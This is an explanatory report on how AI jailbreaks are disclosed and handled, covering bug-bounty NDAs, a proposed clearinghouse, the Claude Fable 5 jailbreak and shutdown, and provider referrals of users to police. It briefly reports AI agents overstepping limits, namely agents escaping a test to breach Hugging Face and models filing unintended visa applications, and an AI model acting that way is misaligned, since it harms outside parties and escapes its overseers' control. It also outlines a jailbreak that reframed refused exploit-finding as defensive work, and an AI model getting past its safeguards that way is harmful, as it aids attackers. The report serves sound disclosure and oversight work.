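Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the cyber programme is much more open than the biological one, since Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the US government intervened over Fable 5. Another possible explanation is that defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model discovers but can't patch a biological weapon recipe. That would justify keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder should need permission to warn another company whose model gives the same answers.

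Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She questions why a finder would accept such terms "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without pay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have answered her publicly. Anthropic says the NDA is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality, but that doesn't explain why a fixed jailbreak should remain confidential.

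The NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty may be keeping some skilled people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on Hacker News, where users complained that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet. The commenters were self-selected, so their complaints don't show how many testers the NDA puts off.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep nondisclosure agreements but narrow them. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected providers about the jailbreak. Before signing, a finder can ask for the same exceptions in writing, and should ask whether the agreement covers jailbreaks they already know about.

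### When a competitor's model has the same weakness

Suppose the reader reports her paragraph to the providers of Quill and Inkpot on the same day. Quill's provider blocks it after 10 days and Inkpot's after 60. If she publishes the paragraph on day 10, anyone can use it on Inkpot for the next 50 days. If she waits for both companies to block it, she can't publish until day 60, and a company that never replied could delay her indefinitely.

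Giving both companies the same deadline partly solves this. If she tells them that she will publish a general account on day 45, Inkpot will still be vulnerable for 15 days afterwards, but readers won't have the paragraph. She should also avoid describing the paragraph so precisely that someone could reconstruct it.

If she had first submitted the paragraph to Quill's provider under an NDA like those above, she might not have been free to warn Inkpot's provider. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous. Other companies most need to hear about the jailbreaks that work on the most models, and an NDA can make those the hardest to pass on. Quill's provider could send the warning, but it has little commercial reason to help a competitor.

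A similar problem arose in May 2026 with software flaws found by Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had made available to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic loosened its confidentiality rules so that those partners could warn others. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, and urged OpenAI and other competitors to take a similar approach (Quartz, 2026). His argument applies equally to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

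The other providers need the full prompt because they must reproduce the jailbreak. A government office can usually start with the affected models, the likely harm and the dates of the reports. A body that tests models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can also use the prompt. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and officials may act before anyone has agreed how serious the jailbreak is. In June 2026, a notice to the US government preceded the order that took Fable 5 offline.

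### The argument for permanent secrecy

Software companies can publish old flaws fairly safely because most users eventually install the fix. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier, even after it has been blocked, because the original prompt gives attackers a head start on finding variants that work. The prompt may also work on the provider's next model or on an open-weight one. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". A 90-day embargo on those could end long before they stop being dangerous.

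If a jailbreak gets a model to give accurate instructions for making a weapon, those instructions remain dangerous after the provider has blocked every prompt that produced them. There is no good reason to publish them, even years later.

But these arguments support keeping prompts and answers secret much more than they support hiding that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was, or how long the provider took to respond. If all of that stays private, the provider grades the report, decides when to act and declares the problem fixed, and outsiders can't check any of it. Anthropic gives software maintainers less control, because it sets them a deadline for publication.

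Keeping a jailbreak secret permanently may also protect less than it appears to, because attackers can find similar methods themselves. Barton-Cooper and the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator independently developed prompts that used similar techniques. Finders who get no useful response may also publish everything in frustration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's public release of six Microsoft flaws as an example of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its commitments.

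The best compromise is to decide separately when to publish each kind of information. Weapon instructions should stay private indefinitely. A dangerous prompt should stay private while it, or a close variant, works on any capable model. A finder can usually publish the severity, the affected companies and the dates much sooner, provided that naming a company doesn't lead attackers to a model that is still easy to jailbreak.

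### Pliny's announcement of 24 July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak and said the method would stay private for a disclosure period. This was a change from Pliny's earlier practice. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak on social media almost at once. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for reports of new risks in those models, but Pliny did not submit the findings privately first, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

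The 2026 announcement shows only that Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak, not that it worked across many harmful requests, that the provider reproduced it, or that anyone fixed it. No provider seems to have publicly confirmed the jailbreak, and there seems to be no later account of how the disclosure period ended. Ten days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could easily be someone else's. In the week of 11 July, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) had already reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in the same model within hours.

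Such claims can be disputed even when the finder publishes more. After a researcher posted what they called a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied that the technique didn't defeat the model's safety systems. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that neither side had given complete technical details, so readers couldn't settle the matter.

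Withholding the method was still the right choice if the jailbreak was real. An announcement gives the finder public credit and puts some pressure on the provider, but it also alerts attackers that there is something to look for. The announcement would be more useful if it included the names of the providers that had received a report, the end date of the disclosure period, and a description of what would be published then.

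A finder can also prove that they have a prompt without revealing it, by publishing its hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from a text. Nobody can realistically work backwards from the hash to a long, unpredictable prompt. If the finder later shows the prompt to an independent expert, the expert can recalculate the hash and check that it matches, which proves that the finder had the prompt when they published the hash. Someone still has to test whether the prompt works.

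### What providers already share

Providers can pass jailbreaks to each other without involving the finder. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants.

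The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks;
- threats, such as likely attackers and their methods;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

A company that receives the information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards, testing its models or preparing for incidents. This makes it less risky to tell a competitor about a weakness. The Forum also designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

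The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had used the agreement to exchange whole collections of jailbreaks. In May the Forum said that shared information had led to concrete improvements. It didn't say how many jailbreaks members had shared or how quickly anyone had fixed them, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement works well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

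The Forum is also limited by its membership. DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, three of the services in CERT/CC's 2025 notice, come from companies that aren't members. The Forum plans to bring in other leading AI companies and is exploring how to share information with governments.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do this work for outside finders as well. It would have four functions.

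1. **Take in reports.** The clearinghouse would accept reports all year, check who the finders are, and have them sign a narrower NDA. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to misuse the system, but they could exclude finders who work under a pseudonym, like Pliny.
2. **Grade them.** Staff would score every jailbreak against one rubric, written with the providers' help, and ask outside specialists to check the most dangerous answers. A provider could no longer lower its own grades, though it would still have a say in the rubric.
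3. **Coordinate the fix and the publication.** The clearinghouse would notify every affected provider and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also host shared examples for training safety classifiers, so that a small company wouldn't have to build its own collection.
4. **Reward, credit and report.** After the embargo, it would pay finders, help them publish under their own names, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take.

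The third function could conflict with the Forum's approach. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. That concern is reasonable for information that companies volunteer, but it applies less to a clearinghouse, whose reports would come from outside finders and reach the government whether or not the provider wanted them to.

CNAS instead proposes a government process in which the agencies that test and grade jailbreaks would also coordinate within the US government and authorise publication. They would meet providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Government testers could handle classified information, and providers would find them hard to ignore. But finders would need official permission to publish, so embarrassing findings could be suppressed, and finders outside the United States might prefer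 to deal with someone else.

### Funding, access and deadlines

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating AI companies fund the bounties. The companies would need to agree on their contributions before any reports arrived, since a company that could cut its payments after a bad result could pressure the graders. Charging only the company whose model failed would reward good safeguards, but would give that company a reason to contest every grade or leave. Fixed annual fees, larger for companies with more users, avoid that problem. The clearinghouse should still warn companies that refuse to pay about jailbreaks of their models, because those would harm the public too.

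Access to jailbreaks needs firm limits. 0DIN, a commercial alternative to a clearinghouse, has 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, according to its *Public Disclosures*, and offers customers "hundreds of days of early access." Selling early access pays for the work, but it also means more people learn of a jailbreak before the public does. A clearinghouse could give the full prompt only to affected providers and approved testers, and share any answers about weapons only with the few specialists who have to judge them. Its members would also have to decide which governments to include, and whether to send prompts to makers of open-weight models, who could use them only to improve the next release.

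To set deadlines, the members would have to agree on when the clock starts, what counts as a fix and what happens when time runs out. The clock could start for every provider on the day the clearinghouse confirms the jailbreak. A jailbreak could count as fixed when the prompt and a set of unseen variants succeed less often than an agreed rate. Anthropic's 30-day and 45-day periods for software would be a plausible starting point, since its extra classifier for Fable 5 took about three weeks. A provider that needed to retrain its model could ask for longer if it had a temporary block in place. When the deadline passed, the clearinghouse would publish the jailbreak's severity and the time taken so far, but still withhold the prompt.

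## The Claude Fable 5 case: a jailbreak report that led to a shutdown

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, Anthropic switched it off for every user to comply with a US government order. It was the first time the government had used export controls to stop the public from using an AI model. The people involved still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

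### From release to return

Official statements and published letters establish most of the dates. Much of the detail about the two days before the shutdown comes from unnamed sources in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations | Anthropic |
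| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic | Anthropic, and the letter itself |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Press reports |
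| 26 June | The department lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again | The department's letter |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter of 26 June also let foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations use Mythos 5. Four days later, Lutnick conditionally lifted the remaining controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

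### Why everyone lost access

The order covered only foreign nationals, meaning people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, but it applied wherever they were. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered an engineer in California on a work visa, even if she worked for Anthropic.

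Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Lutnick's letter also warned of criminal and civil penalties. Switching the models off for everyone was the safest way to comply, though Reddie suggests it may also have served a political purpose.

The department's power to do this is doubtful. It used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. He pointed out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing rules have not traditionally covered it.

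Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never receives the model's files, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter restricted every foreigner, yet it also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few named countries. The company Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on them.

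### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer, read the researchers' paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security problems, using open-source programs with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but complied when they recast the request as routine defensive work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

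Such scripts let a defender confirm that a repair works, but someone can also develop them into attack code. Moussouris acknowledged this in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). She added that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June the company added that Fable 5 had, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company reproduced that demonstration on weaker models and found that several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

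This comparison is good evidence that the answers in the paper gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could get Fable 5 to do. Published and planted flaws are often easy to find, so weaker models might well find them even if the technique could get Fable 5 to do harder work. A more convincing test would use difficult, unpublished flaws that only the strongest model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no such test.

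### Whom Amazon told first

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, though the evidence is thin. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but cite no source for this. Their two sources familiar with Amazon say that Jassy then mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to raise it with Bessent.

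Axios' sources describe a more deliberate approach, saying Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. They also say at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. None of these accounts gives the date Anthropic received the report, but Anthropic had it by Friday evening, when it said in a statement that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order.

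The government may have asked for the test. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

If Amazon did go to Anthropic first, it followed the usual practice for reporting a software flaw. But between the model's release and the order, Anthropic had at most three days, and probably less, to reproduce the jailbreak and respond.

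### What officials asked Anthropic to do

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's account. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes him as writing that "Dario refused". His account is secondhand, since he introduced it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

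In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's first position was that the problem wasn't real and that the company would do nothing about it. An unnamed source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem.

The timing is also in dispute. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's source described a 1 pm call in which the administration set a 90-minute deadline, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Both accounts could be accurate if the earlier conversations were about the jailbreak and the 1 pm call was the ultimatum. But another source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw a national security threat.

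If the deadline was ninety minutes, as Anthropic's source describes, Anthropic had no real option to fix the model instead of withdrawing it, because training and testing a classifier takes longer than that. Ninety minutes may be long enough to switch a model off, although Anthropic took more than four hours after the letter arrived.

| | How serious was the jailbreak? | Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Stake in the dispute |
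|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrow, with nothing that weaker models couldn't do | No, according to an unnamed source close to the company | Its most powerful public model was offline |
| Sacks and other officials | Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Yes | The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models |
| Amazon | No public view | No public view | It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and competes with it for business customers |
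| Moussouris | Ordinary defensive work, not a real bypass | No public view | Anthropic asked for her opinion, and her company advises on handling flaws |

### Was the shutdown proportionate?

The government had reasons to worry. Anthropic had called its Mythos models too dangerous for general release, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the same abilities. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and for longer agent tasks within days, though Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Then a company that knew the model well reported a bypass, and only Anthropic, which was selling the model, called it minor. A pause of a few days would do little harm compared with an attack on the banking system.

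Officials may have had other evidence. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the White House knew this, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak.

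Some officials wanted controls before anyone reported the jailbreak. The administration had threatened to impose them weeks earlier in response to a foreign telecoms company's access to Mythos, according to Axios. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

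The government's case is weakest on verification. A software maintainer normally gets steps that reproduce the flaw, but Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence and that the letter didn't explain the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one.

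The government doesn't seem to have published that evaluation. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with a finding that the original safeguards were weak enough to justify a worldwide shutdown. The shutdown makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about who could get Mythos.

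The deadline was also far shorter than any in software practice. Anthropic's policy for other companies' software allows seven days even when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. A shorter deadline is reasonable for a hosted model, which is easier to switch off than software on other people's machines, but it should still leave time to reproduce the problem.

The British authorities' response to the PHP flaws that October also involved switching systems off. Those flaws were confirmed, but nobody has shown that the Fable 5 jailbreak was comparably dangerous.

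Officials could have taken a milder step and asked Anthropic to send more borderline security requests to a weaker model while CAISI tested the report. Anthropic eventually did something close to this, and it could have offered this on the Friday while still arguing that the jailbreak was minor. On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to this jailbreak, though undisclosed evidence of real misuse could change that.

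Some critics suspected a political motive. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Sacks denied any link to the earlier disputes. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. On 18 June, a group of House members questioned this new use of export law in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

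The shutdown may also discourage future reports. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A company that reports a jailbreak could lose a tool its own staff use. According to an Amazon engineer who spoke to Herrera and Nolan, employees were joking that their company had "snitched", and some regretted never getting to try Fable 5.

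### The fix and its price

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The model may still occasionally give some information, but Anthropic says it won't be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The price is that the classifier stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more.

Moussouris had predicted this problem in June, when she argued that nobody could block the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code, since defenders ask for the same thing every day. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos and must accept the wider blocks. Her most vivid example is a question about bee flatulence that triggered a biological weapons filter, so it doesn't show how often the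 new cyber classifier makes mistakes.

Still, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports her main point, because blocking the technique in Fable 5 hinders attackers very little but inconveniences programmers every day. The fix probably did more to end the dispute with the government than to prevent attacks.

### Where the US government takes jailbreak reports

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its proposal for a standing process under CAISI and the NSA. The provider might only have to fix a minor jailbreak, but more serious ones could lead to identity checks or, at the extreme, a shutdown. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. There is no public sign that the two agencies had set up such a process by early December 2026.

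When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards so that the government can test them. The company didn't define "significant" or set a deadline. It could make the promise easier to check by tying it to the severity scale it has since drafted, for instance by committing to notify officials within a day of any jailbreak in the top two classes.

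It also promised to take part in a clearinghouse that the president had ordered on 2 June. The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, under section 2(d) of the order, and the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA run it, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily.

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, however. According to the law firm Steptoe, it coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them, and gets patches out. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that it coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. It could handle a new software flaw found with a jailbroken model, but the jailbreak itself has no obvious place there. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse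 faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had promised too much even for software, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The White House may be setting up a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing. One model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The White House's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Days later, it told Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

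It isn't clear whether "other incidents" will include a jailbreak that nobody has misused. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

For now, the United States has no government office dedicated to jailbreak reports. CERT/CC has published jailbreaks before and is a sensible place to ask. Much of the Fable 5 dispute was about what the report had shown, so someone who finds a jailbreak and approaches officials should tell the provider on the same day and give both the same account of what the jailbreak did and on which code or questions.

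### Legal duties to report incidents

California and the EU already require reports of some AI incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. The table gives the main terms as adopted in 2025.

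| Rules | What has to happen | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | The incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
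| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

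Neither set of rules lists a jailbreak by itself as a reportable event. A provider that learns of a universal jailbreak for weapons instructions, but sees no sign that anyone has used it, probably has no duty to report it under either set. The researchers tried the Fable 5 jailbreak only on known and planted flaws, so it almost certainly fell below both reporting thresholds.

A more serious case in 2026 shows how high California's threshold for mandatory reporting is. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said this did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation after a report.

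## When a provider bans a user or tells the police

The reporting rules in California and the EU cover incidents, not individual users who seem to be planning a crime. A provider that suspects such a user largely decides for itself whether to dismiss the alert, ban the account, or refer the user to the police. A jailbreak makes this decision harder, because the same alert can come from someone copying a trick from social media, a researcher testing the safeguards, or someone who intends to hurt people.

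### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence on ChatGPT.

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, and tools that compare files with known harmful material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity, the conversation around it and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
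3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases in more depth, using structured criteria to judge the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

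Most bans involve only OpenAI and the user. The company has also announced a milder measure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

OpenAI's usage rules also forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so a user could lose an account over a jailbreak that harmed nobody. Referring a user to the police should require more evidence than a jailbreak, which shows that someone wanted a blocked answer but not what they meant to do with it.

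Before closing an account, the provider should preserve the conversations, their dates and times, the model version and the account details. It should take particular care to keep the model's replies, because the prompts alone don't show whether the jailbreak worked or what help the user got. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets the police require a covered service to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant or another order.

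The police can also approach the provider first. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) gives them user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. A warrant needs approval from a judge, who is independent of the company and the police, whereas only the provider's own staff examine the grounds for an emergency referral before the police receive it.

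### What the thresholds cover, and how many referrals follow

| OpenAI's decision | Written test |
|---|---|
| Ban an account | The user has committed a bannable breach of the usage rules |
| Refer a user to the police | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Answer a government request | Valid legal process, or a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury |

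OpenAI used to describe a narrower test for referring users to the police, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", in a passage quoted by Futurism. Users can now meet the test without ever mentioning a target, a method or a date. The April statement is mainly about violence, though, and gives no separate threshold for someone who uses a jailbreak to commit fraud or write ransomware. These crimes may do great harm without putting anyone in immediate physical danger.

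These tests apply only to OpenAI. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but that promise doesn't establish when Anthropic would send one user's conversations to the police. Anyone comparing OpenAI with Anthropic or Google should ask each company what its written test for a referral is, who applies it, and how many referrals the company makes.

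OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company didn't break the figure down by country or type of threat, compare it with an earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to charges. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by The Record, so OpenAI made roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users over the three months.

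OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful figures would be how many people the automated systems flagged, how many of those people the reviewers referred to the police, and what the police found. With these, outsiders could estimate how often the company reports harmless people to the police.

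### Telling a curious user from a criminal

A reviewer who sees a jailbreak has to work out why someone used it. The table is a rough guide.

| | Curious user | Researcher | Person preparing a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | A prompt that is circulating online, tried on scattered or silly subjects | The same requests many times, with and without the jailbreak | One target or task, with questions about practical obstacles |
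| After the jailbreak works | Loses interest or shows friends | Records the result and reports it | Asks for more detail and tries to use the answer |
| Evidence outside the chat | The same prompt on social media | A bounty application or a report to the provider | Purchases, threats to a victim, stolen data |
| Why a reviewer may be wrong | Curious people ask about appalling things | A criminal can claim to be a researcher | A novelist or a tester may ask the same questions |

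GAO's covert tests of chatbots show that a chat can mislead a reviewer. Someone reading the investigators' conversations about attack plans would have had good reason to call the police, and couldn't have known from the chats that the users worked for Congress.

Researchers can make themselves easier to recognise by stopping after one full answer and sending the provider a report with the account name and the time of the test. A reviewer can then match the report with the alert. This works only if the provider reads its reports and the people who read them talk to the people who ban accounts. Otherwise, the provider may ban someone who was trying to help.

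A reviewer at an AI company can't be sure from a chat alone who was typing, whether the user was writing fiction, or whether a weapon exists. In the Florida case below, a man told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Unlike the reviewer, police can check a claim like that by searching a home or asking a gun shop.

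### The Florida referral

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. In May, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed it to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office.

The sheriff's office received two months of the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. An officer who read them thought they showed planning and rehearsal rather than vague venting. By then the threats extended to the woman's family.

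Officers went to check that the woman was safe. She told them he had kept contacting her through phone numbers generated by different apps, and she had saved screenshots of many of the messages. Detectives compared these with the ChatGPT records and found details that pointed to him. They arrested him the same month.

In June, prosecutors charged him with three felonies that together carried up to 25 years in prison: aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. He pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August. The judge withheld adjudication, which left him without a felony conviction, and sentenced him to eight years' probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. He must also stay away from weapons, have a mental health evaluation, attend a programme for domestic abusers and have no contact with the woman. Colton (2026), in *Man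 Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, took these terms from court records. 中华网's *美国男子欲奸杀前女友被ChatGPT报警 聊天记录暴露犯罪计划* (2026) gives five years' probation, but USA Today's figure of eight matches the court record.

Nobody has reported that he used a jailbreak. He seems to have typed his threats openly, so the case shows that a referral can reach the police and lead to a guilty plea, but not that a provider can catch someone who disguises their requests. The woman's screenshots also mattered a great deal, because it would have been hard to prove stalking from only the plans he had sent to a chatbot.

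According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, the man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill her by the end of the month. If that date is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the police heard of the threat. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's systems missed the early messages or reviewers read them and waited.

A Brazilian case from the same year is less settled. Police accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would murder his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Rijo notes that OpenAI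 cited this case as evidence that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, but the case is weak evidence of that while the man contests the accusation.

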